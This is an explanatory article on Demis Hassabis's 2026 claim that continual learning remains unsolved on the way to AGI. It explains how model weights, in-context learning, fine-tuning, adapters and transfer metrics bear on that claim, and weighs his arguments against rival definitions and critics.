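# Demis Hassabis on continual learning as an unsolved problem on the path to AGI

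## What Hassabis said in January 2026, and how a language model stores what it knows

Continual learning is the ability to learn and retain new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience without losing older ones. People do this all the time. An employee who hears on Monday that the firm closes its books in June still knows it on Tuesday, and can still read a balance sheet. By contrast, developers train the large language models behind assistants such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on an enormous body of text before release, and the numbers that make up each model then stay the same until its next update.

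In an interview at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis named continual learning among the advances he thought were probably still needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

Hassabis programmed AI for games and studied computer science at Cambridge before turning to cognitive neuroscience, as he told the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. He founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*, and it became part of Google in 2014. Nolan (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, the laboratory's system for predicting protein shapes. At the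 time of the interview he was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which Google formed by merging DeepMind with another of its AI teams. He has since left that post. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over the laboratory. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

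### The exchange at Davos

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis in a live recording during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. The Big Technology Podcast released it on 21 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026). Kantrowitz (2026) published a text version, lightly edited for length and clarity, on 29 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*.

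Continual learning came up early. Kantrowitz put a sceptic's case to Hassabis: developers have piled tricks on top of language models, and a model may look something up online "but it won't remember what it learns". Was that a limit of the whole approach? Hassabis answered that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. He then listed what they might concern:

- continual learning;
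- better memory;
- longer context windows, or rather more efficient ones, which would store only what is important, as he said the brain does;
- better long-term reasoning and planning.

(A context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time.) The list is longer than "one or two", and he did not say which items would need their own breakthrough. He also left open whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough, but said that "if you were to push me", he would probably side with those who expect to need new ones. Either way, he was sure that large foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as Gemini, would be a key component of AGI.

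Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that week on what appears to be the same talk, since the quotations match almost word for word. Kahn's list differs only in having the ability to learn from just a few examples instead of context windows. Kantrowitz's text doesn't include that ability, so it may come from a passage he cut or from another of Hassabis's appearances at Davos.

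A few minutes later Hassabis said that for him learning is "synonymous with intelligence". Kantrowitz replied that these models still cannot continually learn and have a "goldfish brain". They can search the internet and figure things out, he said, "but the underlying model doesn't change". He asked how anyone could solve that.

Hassabis offered "some clues", starting with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself, which he thought was Google's best past work on the problem. Games are much easier than the messy real world, however, and he did not yet know whether such techniques would carry over or whether researchers could blend them with foundation models. Those models learn during training, and he would love them to learn "out in the wild" as well, including about the individual user. Google had released a first version of this "just last week", he said,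 referring to Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini consult a user's emails and photos. Woodward (2026) had announced it on 14 January in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Hassabis called it "baby steps". Ideally, he said, a system would do more than hold the user's data in the context window and would use something deeper that, "as you say, actually changes the model over time", but "that technique has not been cracked yet".

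### What "that technique" refers to

The last sentence was widely repeated, but most readers saw a broader version of it. In his introduction, Kantrowitz wrote that figuring out how to get AI to learn continuously is a problem that "has not been cracked yet". Only the quoted words are from Hassabis. In the transcript, they refer to a technique that changes the model itself, which he contrasts with keeping a user's data in the context window.

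The summary is fair enough, since Kantrowitz had asked how to solve "the continual learning problem" and Hassabis had already listed continual learning among the missing pieces. But the two wordings don't always cover the same systems. If an assistant kept flawless notes on every user and reread them before each reply, someone could reasonably say that it learns continuously. It would not meet Hassabis's description, because the underlying model would not have changed.

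Hassabis said that one would "ideally" have a changing model, which is weaker than saying that AGI is impossible without it. "Not cracked" was his judgment about the state of research. As the head of one laboratory, he could know his own company's unpublished work but not his rivals'.

In the transcript, the phrase "goldfish brain" is Kantrowitz's, not Hassabis's, though Hassabis's "as you say" shows that he accepted the point behind it. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, a news report on the interview, presents the phrase as part of Hassabis's view.

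### Weights, and how training sets them

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write a reply, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Each computation involves a vast number of multiplications and additions, and the numbers the model multiplies by are its weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The weights hold the model's lasting knowledge, and it has no separate store of facts.

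Training sets the weights. At the start they are random and so are the predictions. The developer shows the model a piece of real text, hides the next token and measures how badly the model predicted it. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: near zero for a confident correct prediction, large for a confident wrong one. Calculus then yields the gradient of the loss, a list that states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves every weight a small distance the other way:

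new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

As a toy example of the rule, take a model with a single weight w that completes the sentence "The firm closes its books in" and whose only possible outputs are June and December. Let the probability of June be 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If w is −2, June has a probability of about 12% and December 88%. The correct word is June, so the loss is −ln(0.12), or about 2.1, and the gradient is −0.88. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weight is −2 + 0.44 = −1.56, and the probability of June rises to 17%. After six such steps, June is the more likely word.

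Real training repeats steps like this over trillions of tokens. Unlike in the toy example, no single weight stores the month in which a firm closes its books. Each fact depends on the combined effect of many weights, and each of those weights also affects predictions about other things. So nobody can correct one fact in the model the way they would correct an entry in a database.

After training ends, the model answers users with the same multiplications and additions as before, but the developer no longer computes a loss or a gradient, or updates the weights. A model in this state is called frozen.

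### A correction on Monday, a new conversation on Tuesday

Suppose a user asks an assistant on Monday for a timetable for their firm's annual accounts. The assistant assumes the firm closes its books in December. The user replies that it closes them in June, and the assistant produces a correct timetable. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation and asks for a list of tax deadlines, and the assistant again assumes the books close in December.

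Both days follow from one expression. Write θ for all the weights together. The model's reply then depends on

P(reply | text in the context window; θ)

On Monday the window held the request, the faulty timetable and the correction. On Tuesday it held only the new request. The correction was only in Monday's text, not in θ, which was the same on both days.

What happened on Monday is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to information in its context window without any change to its weights. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes in-context learning from pretraining and fine-tuning, which change a model's parameters (another word for weights). In-context learning also takes little compute, since it needs a few examples in the prompt and one pass through the model. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026)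 points out that a series of tasks inside one window can help or interfere with one another, much as successive rounds of training can, even though the weights don't change.

Within a single conversation, such corrections work well. In an experiment on harmful chatbot replies, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports correcting every eligible reply: 54 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 142 from ChatGPT 5.2 and nearly 1,600 from each of several models that seldom refused. Every time, the model acknowledged the harm and agreed with the criticism before the conversation ended. This result may owe as much to how readily chatbots agree as to anything like learning. The experimenters also gave the models the original prompts again in fresh sessions, on the same day and a week later. More tellingly, they assumed that a correction in one session could not affect another, because the sessions share no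 state.

Other researchers describe the loss in similar terms. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that a model may improve its answer while the user's feedback is in the context window, but the improvement disappears once the feedback is gone. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan (2026) writes that an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) that works out a difficult request today starts from nothing when the same request comes back tomorrow. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), what a model learns in context may never transfer to its more persistent levels.

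Users do not always expect this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) collects cases of people who referred to earlier conversations as if the model could consult them. One wrote, "i gave you the script already". Another said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the model offered to continue that conversation even though it had no record of it.

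Some assistants now get June right on Tuesday because the software around the model saves a note on Monday and copies it into Tuesday's window. The note changes the text the model reads but not θ. The difficulty is then choosing what to put in the window. Gemini 3's window holds one million tokens, but *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The paper also describes a failed correction, in which a user tells the model that they don't usually eat steak and the model suggests a steakhouse a week later.

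### Ways of changing the weights

Developers do have methods for changing the weights of a finished model, and any of them could in principle carry Monday's correction into θ.

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a model on new data with the same update rule used in its original training. The developer would turn Monday's exchange into examples in which the right answer is June, then take gradient steps on them until the model gave that answer without the exchange in its context window.

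Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing power in a model with hundreds of billions of them. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the model's own weights stay fixed. For example, a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, so that an input x now produces Wx + BAx. A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. An adapter is small enough that a company could keep a separate one for each customer, and removing it restores the original model exactly. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) presents training a small part while keeping a large backbone frozen as a way to add knowledge to a model without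 overwriting the old.

In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which carries more information than a single correct word. The teacher and student can be copies of the same model. For example, the teacher might have Monday's correction in its context window, and so give June a probability of 95%, while the student sees only the question. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities moves the information from the correction into the student's weights.

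Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct answer to copy. The model produces several attempts, something scores them, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This works only if the model sometimes produces good answers and the score is reliable. If the right answer is June and the model gives it 12% of the time, about one attempt in eight earns a reward, but training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. AlphaZero learned this way, and its score was indisputable because the rules of a game determine who has won. A remark typed into a chat window is much harder to score, because the user may be mistaken, joking, or talking about a different firm.

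Changing a model's weights is routine, so that cannot be the technique Hassabis called uncracked. Monday's user would need a model that updated itself from one passing remark, kept the change, applied it only to this firm, and lost nothing else it had learned. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* addresses scope, noting that a single message can imply several changes that hold under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, providers update deployed models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, not after each conversation.

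## What counts as continual learning

Hassabis wanted the model itself to change. Researchers disagree about whether a system that only saves notes and reads them back also counts as learning continually, and therefore about how much of the problem remains unsolved.

### Learning task B without losing task A

For most of the field's history, continual learning meant training a neural network on a new task without losing its ability to do earlier ones. The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem to research from 1989, which showed that successive updates to the same weights could overwrite what a network had learned. This sharp loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

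*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the standard formal version of the problem. Tasks arrive in a sequence. When task k arrives, the developer can train on its data but has little or no access to data from earlier tasks. The aim is still to keep the total expected loss over all k tasks low. If the old data were fully available, the developer could train on everything at once. The network also needs plasticity, the capacity to keep learning new things, which conflicts with retaining old ones because fixing the weights to prevent forgetting would also prevent learning.

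Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed a stricter version of continual learning in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They objected that most experiments used a few tasks with many examples each, and let the network go over the examples several times. They wanted a "more human-like" setting with many tasks, few examples of each, and only one look at every example. A model gets similarly little to learn from when a user mentions the June year-end once, in passing.

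According to Hou and colleagues, the classical work rested on three assumptions that it rarely stated: learning happens in a training stage before release, the weights hold what the system has learned, and gradient-based training on supplied data does the updating. The survey turns these assumptions into questions about when a method learns, where it stores the result and how it makes the update. A note-writing assistant differs from the classical work on all three, since it learns after release, stores the result in a text file and computes no gradient.

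### Growing competence as the world changes

A group at UC Berkeley and elsewhere considers the older definition incomplete. Its 2026 paper, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, defines continual learning as "the problem of increasing competence as the world changes". This change can happen along two axes, which the group calls space and time.

Along the space axis, the model moves to a new domain, which is the older problem of tasks A and B. The group's test goes from using software tools to questions about company finances, and then to biology.

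Along the time axis, the task stays the same and the world moves. It can do so in three ways:

- **Slow drift.** The model reads companies' annual reports and predicts whether each share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days, training on one year's reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. Some patterns in how firms describe risk last for years, while others disappear, for instance after the start of the pandemic. The model should keep the lasting patterns and ignore the rest.
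- **Discrete changes of fact.** Here the model has to rewrite one belief and leave its neighbours alone. When Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind, the right answer to who runs the laboratory changed, but the right answer to who founded it did not. The group built its test from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, with a separate set of unchanged facts to catch collateral damage. It calls the failure to update properly "catastrophic memorizing".
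- **An environment altered by the agent's own actions.** An agent working in a copy of Gmail creates a label, renames it and then applies the renamed label to a particular email. The last step depends on what the agent itself did before.

The Gmail case fits the definition less well than the others. Each chain of steps ran in a single conversation, so an agent could in principle succeed by rereading its earlier actions, without retaining anything afterwards. The group therefore also tested whether lessons from earlier chains improved success on later ones.

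The Berkeley definition doesn't require any particular mechanism. Between one stage and the next, a system may change its weights, edit its instructions, write to an external memory, attach an adapter or do nothing. *Continual Learning Exam* puts the same idea into a formula. Let θ be the weights, as before, and let s be everything the surrounding software saves, such as notes and reusable procedures. Learning from an experience e is then an update

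(θ, s) → (θ′, s′)

and in a frozen model it becomes (θ, s) → (θ, s′). The paper goes on to test 17 combinations of model and software on sequences of professional tasks, all with frozen weights. Under the classical definition there would have been no continual learning to examine.

Hou and colleagues argue that the software around a model serves as a functional substitute for continual learning but does not yet qualify as it. They reserve the term for systems that acquire abilities autonomously, through their own interaction with the environment, whereas a person usually writes and revises the rule file that a coding assistant follows. They accept some systems that store everything outside the weights, such as Voyager, an agent that writes skills as code and keeps them for reuse, though they consider such methods immature. Their main objection therefore concerns who does the learning, and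 it may not apply to a chatbot that decides for itself what to write down.

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) takes a stricter view and calls summaries carried from one session to the next "a workaround, not learning". It argues that the summaries compete for limited space in the context window and degrade with repeated compression. These are good reasons to doubt that notes work well over many months, but they don't settle whether notes count as learning, because a larger window or better compression would weaken both objections.

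### Memory, context, personalization and retraining

Hassabis's own terminology has shifted. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" interchangeably with continual learning. It quotes a January 2025 interview in which he named long-term memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning as missing, and contrasts it with a later podcast in which he explicitly named continual learning. His Davos list, as Kantrowitz published it, however, listed memory and continual learning separately. The essay *Continual Learning* also treats the two as closely tied, citing the near-total lack of progress on "long-term memory storage", one of the abilities in a proposed definition of AGI, as evidence that AI cannot learn continually.

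A system can have an excellent long-term memory and still learn very little. For example, it could recall every word of last year's conversations but make the same bookkeeping mistake each month. *Continual Learning Exam* makes this distinction between kinds of test: a memory benchmark such as LoCoMo tests whether a system can answer questions about past conversations, but not whether the retained information improves its later work.

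In-context learning is closer to continual learning. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, call it an efficient and successful form of continual learning, though one limited to the context window. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* more cautiously describes its effects as "reminiscent of continual learning". For learning after release, Hou and colleagues require the system to write what it learned back into itself, in its weights or some other store, so that it affects later behaviour. In-context learning alone does not meet this requirement once the conversation ends.

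Some methods that change the weights also fail to retain what they learn. In test-time training, a system adjusts some of its weights using the input it is processing. In-place TTT, one such method in the Berkeley group's comparison, resets these adjustments between inputs, so they don't last. Changing the weights is therefore not enough for continual learning, whether or not it is necessary.

Personalization means that a system suits a particular user. A setting such as "always reply in French" can personalize a system without any learning, and a system that kept up with tax law could learn continually while treating every user alike. Hassabis tends to mention personalization and continual learning together, as he did at Davos. dig.watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems* reports that he made a similar link at an AI summit in New Delhi, where he said that models can't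 adapt to new contexts or personalize their responses over time because their training is completed before release.

The sources disagree more sharply about whether periodic retraining counts. The forum post defines continual learning as learning in every new moment instead of only when a new training run happens every few months. Behrouz and colleagues likewise hold that a continual learner has no separate training and test times, and is either taking in new data or working through what it already has. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, say continual learning can occur at several stages, including continued pretraining. Their catalogue of benchmarks includes TiC-LM, in which a model trains on 114 snapshots of the web in chronological order.

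### Four hard cases

None of these authors judged all four cases below, so the verdicts are inferred from their definitions. The older definition is used here in its formal version, in which the system stores what it learns in its weights.

| Case | Older definition | Berkeley definition | Hassabis's stricter demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that writes notes to itself | No | Yes, if the notes make it more competent | No |
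| A model retrained every month | Yes, if training continues from the old weights | Yes, if it keeps up with the changes | Only in part |
| A user's private adapter | Yes, if it keeps learning and retains the old | Yes, on the same condition as the notes | Probably yes |
| A person with amnesia and a perfect notebook | No | Yes, for person and notebook together | No |

A simple way to apply Hassabis's demand is to ask the system the same question before and after the experience, with no notes in the context window. If the model itself has learned something relevant, the probabilities of its replies will have changed.

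The note-writing chatbot fails the formal definition, because without its note it returns to its December state. But it does very well by the informal standard of learning B without losing A, because a new note about the year-end doesn't impair its ability to read a balance sheet. Much of the disagreement over such systems comes from confusing the two standards.

Whether monthly retraining involves the older problem, learning tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones, depends on how the developer does it. If each month's training starts from last month's weights and uses mostly new data, it is a textbook case. If the developer starts from random weights and trains on all the data, old and new, there is no sequence of tasks, and a new model replaces the old one. Both methods change the weights each month, which meets half of Hassabis's demand, but the model still doesn't learn in use,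 which is the other half.

Suppose a system trains a small adapter every night on one user's conversations from that day. On Tuesday the model answers the bare question with "June". Although the model's original weights stay fixed, Hou and colleagues class adapters with the weights, as trainable parameters inside or attached to the model, and the adapter takes part in computing every reply. It also confines the change to one user, as the correction about June requires. However, an adapter trained only once would be personalization without continual learning, and one that learned "June" but forgot basic accounting would fail the older definition. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* notes that researchers have begun to explore personalization through weights, but that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave them frozen.

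The last case builds on an analogy that Behrouz and colleagues take from *Nested Learning*. People with anterograde amnesia keep their older memories but cannot form new ones after the condition begins, so they have only the immediate present and the distant past. A language model similarly has only its context window and what its weights absorbed during pretraining.

If this person had a notebook that contained everything they had been told and always opened at the right page, they would do as well on a test of facts as a colleague with a healthy memory. The person and notebook together would meet the Berkeley definition because the pair grows more competent, but they would not meet Hassabis's demand because the person's own memory has not changed. Skills are harder to judge than facts. With written instructions for auditing accounts, the person could follow the steps, but perhaps as a beginner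 every time. A model can read and apply instructions much faster than a person can, so we can't infer from this analogy how capable notes could make a model.

### Backward and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also proposed a way to measure what a system gains and loses. The system learns in stages, and after each stage the researchers test it on every stage, including those still to come. The accuracies form a table that the Berkeley group calls a forgetting matrix. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on stage j's test after training on stage i, with row 0 for the base model before any update. An invented example with three stages, in per cent:

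| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After stage one | 80 | 35 | 30 |
| After stage two | 60 | 75 | 40 |
| After stage three | 50 | 65 | 80 |

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier stages between the moment the system finished learning each one and the end of all K stages:

BWT = [sum over k = 1 to K−1 of (R(K, k) − R(k, k))] / (K − 1)

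Accuracy on test 1 fell from 80 to 50 and on test 2 from 75 to 65. Backward transfer is therefore (−30 − 10)/2 = −20, so the model lost an average of 20 percentage points on the earlier tests. A large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting, while a positive value means that later stages improved the model's earlier skills.

Forward transfer is the average head start that earlier stages give on a stage the system has not yet trained on:

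FWT = [sum over k = 2 to K of (R(k−1, k) − R(0, k))] / (K − 1)

Accuracy on test 2 was 35 just before stage two, and accuracy on test 3 was 40 just before stage three. The base model scored 30 on both. Forward transfer is therefore (5 + 10)/2 = +7.5, meaning that earlier training raised accuracy on stages the system had not yet trained on by an average of 7.5 points. The Berkeley group considers this the clearer signal because it tests whether the system has learned something that carries over.

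Neither number measures how good the model is at the end. Its final average is 65%, more than double the base model's 30%, and even on test 1 it scores 20 points higher than it did at the start. A frozen model with no notes would score 30% on every test, so its backward transfer would be zero, which looks better than −20. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore also report average final accuracy, and use the transfer scores to choose between models with similar averages.

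Backward transfer can also mislead when facts change. Suppose test 1 asks who runs Google DeepMind and is still graded against the answer from January 2026. A model that correctly learned about Kavukcuoglu in August would score lower, and the formula would count the correction as forgetting. The Berkeley group's separate set of unchanged facts avoids this problem, because a lower score on those facts does reflect forgetting.

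Forward transfer scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the baseline varies. The formula above subtracts the accuracy of the base model, which for a language model already reflects extensive pretraining. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the accuracy of a network with random weights. If every question in the example had four options, such a network would score about 25%, and forward transfer would be +12.5. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on detecting malicious software, subtracts nothing and averages the raw accuracies on all stages still to come, which gives 35 in the example. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead measures how much better the system does on a stage it has just learned than a separate model trained on that stage alone. If separate models scored 70% on test 2 and 78% on test 3, the score would be +3.5.

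## Why Hassabis thinks general intelligence has to keep learning

Defining continual learning doesn't settle whether a general intelligence needs it. Hassabis has given his reasons piecemeal, over several interviews, and they fit together into an argument:

1. An AGI has every cognitive ability that people have.
2. "General" means able to learn, in any domain.
3. Today's models stop learning when their training ends.
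4. Scaling up the methods researchers already know will probably not change that.

Statements 1 to 3 imply that today's models are not AGI, and according to statement 4, getting there will probably take a new idea. A shorter version of the argument omits statement 2. People keep learning all their lives, so a system with every human cognitive ability would have to as well.

### A definition with Einstein in it

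Hassabis measures AGI against the human mind because the brain is "the only existence proof we have" that general intelligence is possible, he said in an April interview that Versolexis transcribed. "My definition of AGI has never changed," he said in Delhi in February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). At Davos he said an AGI system should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and should also have the physical skill of elite athletes.

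Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Kantrowitz late in 2025 that AGI was "under-defined". He wished everyone could agree that we had already "whooshed by" it and were on the way to superintelligence. Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis, who answered "absolutely not" and said AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

That answers Altman's motives better than his complaint, because people do use the word in different ways. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, thinks that chatbots already meet the definition and that Silicon Valley keeps moving the goalposts, according to newscontroller's *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider report. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a similar argument, that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker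 evidence than language models now provide. The comparison is awkward for Hassabis, since hardly anyone could meet his standard. Kantrowitz suggested that a system with all those talents would count as superintelligent. Hassabis replied that individual humans had managed such things, which is true, but no one person has managed all of them.

Continual learning is easier to defend than the rest of Hassabis's definition. Very few people have founded a branch of physics, but almost anyone can start a new job and learn when the firm closes its books. A definition based on an ordinary office worker instead of Einstein would therefore still require continual learning. Only a different kind of definition would leave it out, such as one that counts the tasks a system can do on the day of its release.

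The test Hassabis proposes for AGI doesn't measure continual learning. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his "Einstein test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. A frozen model could pass by working out the theory in one long session without storing any of it in its weights.

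The test does measure originality, which Hassabis ranks above solving problems that others have posed. In Y Combinator's *How to Build the Future* (2026), a talk with the start-up investor Garry Tan, he said that solving something like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be amazing. But he thought that devising problems of comparable depth would be "another level harder", and his definition of AGI also requires this.

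### Learning as the meaning of "general"

"When we say general, we mean general learning," Hassabis said at Davos. A general system can pick up new knowledge in any domain.

A month earlier he had defended a more technical version of this idea against Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. LeCun had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself specialized. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't hold enough of the possible moves ahead in memory. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he argued that a system is general if its architecture could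 in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both the human brain and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines, after Alan Turing's idealized computer, which can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape.

This version of generality is too broad to support his argument about continual learning. If a foundation model's architecture counts as general because it could learn anything during training, then a frozen model is already general. The comparison with Turing's machine even suggests that a general system doesn't have to change its own rules, since the machine's rules stay fixed while it runs and it stores whatever it must retain on the tape. A chatbot that writes notes similarly keeps the same weights and adds to its files. Turing's result concerns what is possible with unlimited time and tape, so it doesn't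 show whether notes would work well in practice. Hassabis therefore needs the plainer sense of "general" he used at Davos, in which the finished system can itself keep learning new things.

A critic can object, though, that this sense of the word makes Hassabis's conclusion true by definition. If intelligence simply is learning, then a model that has stopped learning falls short even if it can draft accounts, answer letters from the tax office and prove theorems, and no experiment could show otherwise. We would learn how Hassabis uses the word "intelligence", but not where the model fails.

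Hassabis could fall back on the shorter argument, which rests on a fact about people and not on the meaning of "general". Or he could make the empirical claim that people do some work that no system can do unless it keeps learning. An accountant may need months in a firm to understand how it operates, and no earlier training could have included what happened there afterwards. This claim is much more interesting than the one about the word "general", and it would be false if good enough notes let a frozen model do the same work.

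Ordinary usage doesn't support "synonymous" either. People with anterograde amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and few of us would say they are no longer intelligent. Hassabis studied such cases for his doctorate, as Jennifer Aaker of Stanford described in her introduction to a talk published by McDowell (2026). The patients had damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, and he showed that they had lost the ability to imagine a rich scene as well as the ability to recall the past. So whatever lets people store experience may also help them think ahead. This gives his view some support, but the finding is about brains, and a language model can write a detailed scene without being able to store a new memory.

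### Models that stop learning after training

According to The Tribune (2026), Hassabis described continual learning in Delhi as learning after systems have "been trained and put out into the world". Newscontroller quotes him as wanting them to "continually learn online from experience", learn from their context, and perhaps personalize.

Few people dispute that today's models fall short of this, but Hassabis describes the problem too broadly. Models do learn from their context while it stays in the window. In the April interview he first said that these systems "don't learn after you finish training them", and then that they are "not very good at learning further things", which is a weaker claim. The accurate, narrower claim is that a model's weights don't change in use. Whether that is enough for his argument depends on whether a model and its notes count as one system.

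When his interviewer, Harry Stebbings, asked why we don't have continual learning today, Hassabis said that people haven't yet figured out how to integrate new learning into systems they spent months training, although all the leading laboratories are working on it. He added that the brain does this elegantly, probably with the help of sleep. In this account, the difficulty is combining new knowledge with old rather than acquiring it. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini program, holds a similar view, though hardly an independent one, since he and Hassabis have worked on the same models. The Decoder reports that Vinyals would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs.

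### Will scaling be enough?

Language models have gained many abilities simply because developers gave them more weights, data and computing power, and they might gain continual learning the same way, without a breakthrough.

In the talk with Tan, Hassabis named continual learning among several abilities and said that "all of these are going to be required for AGI", according to the transcript of Y Combinator's video *Demis Hassabis*. He was much less sure that achieving them would take new ideas. He said existing techniques might scale up to them with incremental innovation, or there might be one or two big ideas left to find, and he put the odds at "about 50-50".

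In both April interviews, Hassabis gave more evidence about scaling in general than about continual learning. Returns from bigger systems are still "very substantial", he told Stebbings, though smaller than at the start, and it's getting harder to extract the same gains from the same ideas. Neither point is evidence of whether scale would make a model learn in use. Extra weights and data don't make a frozen model update after release. Scale could help in other ways, for instance by making a model better at using what is in its context window, or easier to update without damage. Statement 4 is therefore strong if the goal is a model that changes itself, but much weaker if the goal is a system that behaves as though it did.

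LeCun is more pessimistic about scaling. He said at Davos that large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence, and that they have succeeded "because language is easy". Kahn quotes him as arguing that these models can pass the bar exam, yet we have no domestic robots. LeCun believes a system needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. He left Meta to found a company that aims to build one from video.

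Hassabis told Stebbings that AGI would be built on top of foundation models, as Google DeepMind's world models already are. He rejected the idea that language models are a dead end. For him, the only question was whether foundation models would be a key component of AGI or the only one.

Hassabis and LeCun both think something may be missing from today's language models, and both want world models. They disagree about whether developers can add the missing parts to a language model or have to start from something else. Hassabis's main evidence for building on language models is that they keep improving and have surprised even him. That is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't show that anyone can make them learn continually. LeCun's objection doesn't bear on that question, because a model with a perfect grasp of cause and effect could still be unable to learn after training. If he is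 right about world models, that adds to Hassabis's list of what is missing without removing continual learning from it.

### How his list changed during 2026

| Occasion | What he named as missing | Does AGI need new ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| Davos, January | Continual learning, memory, more efficient context windows, long-term reasoning and planning | Probably |
| Delhi, February | Continual learning, long-term planning, consistency | No estimate in the press reports |
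| Stebbings interview, April | Continual learning, memory, long-term planning, consistency | 50/50 |
| Y Combinator, April | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, consistency | About 50-50 |
| Stanford, May | Nothing by name | No estimate |

The wording for Delhi comes from news reports and the rest from transcripts, of which Kantrowitz's and Stanford's are lightly edited.

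Continual learning comes first on every list Hassabis gives of what today's systems lack. The main later addition is consistency. He calls these systems "jagged" because they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong if a question is phrased in a certain way. He told Stebbings that this inconsistency was maybe one of the biggest problems, so he doesn't treat continual learning as the only obstacle to AGI.

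His estimate also moved, from "probably" to even odds. The change is small, and he had been tentative at Davos, but he gave the same figure both in 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), the podcast with Stebbings released on 7 April, and in the Y Combinator talk released on 29 April.

In the Y Combinator talk, Tan seems to be the first to say that people are cobbling continual learning together "with duct tape", though the automatic transcript doesn't label the speakers. Hassabis agrees, and applies the phrase to putting everything in the context window, which he finds "a bit unsatisfactory". Even if a window held tens of millions of tokens and lost none of them, he says, the system would still have to use resources to find what is relevant to the decision at hand. At present, developers also fill windows with things that are unimportant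 or wrong.

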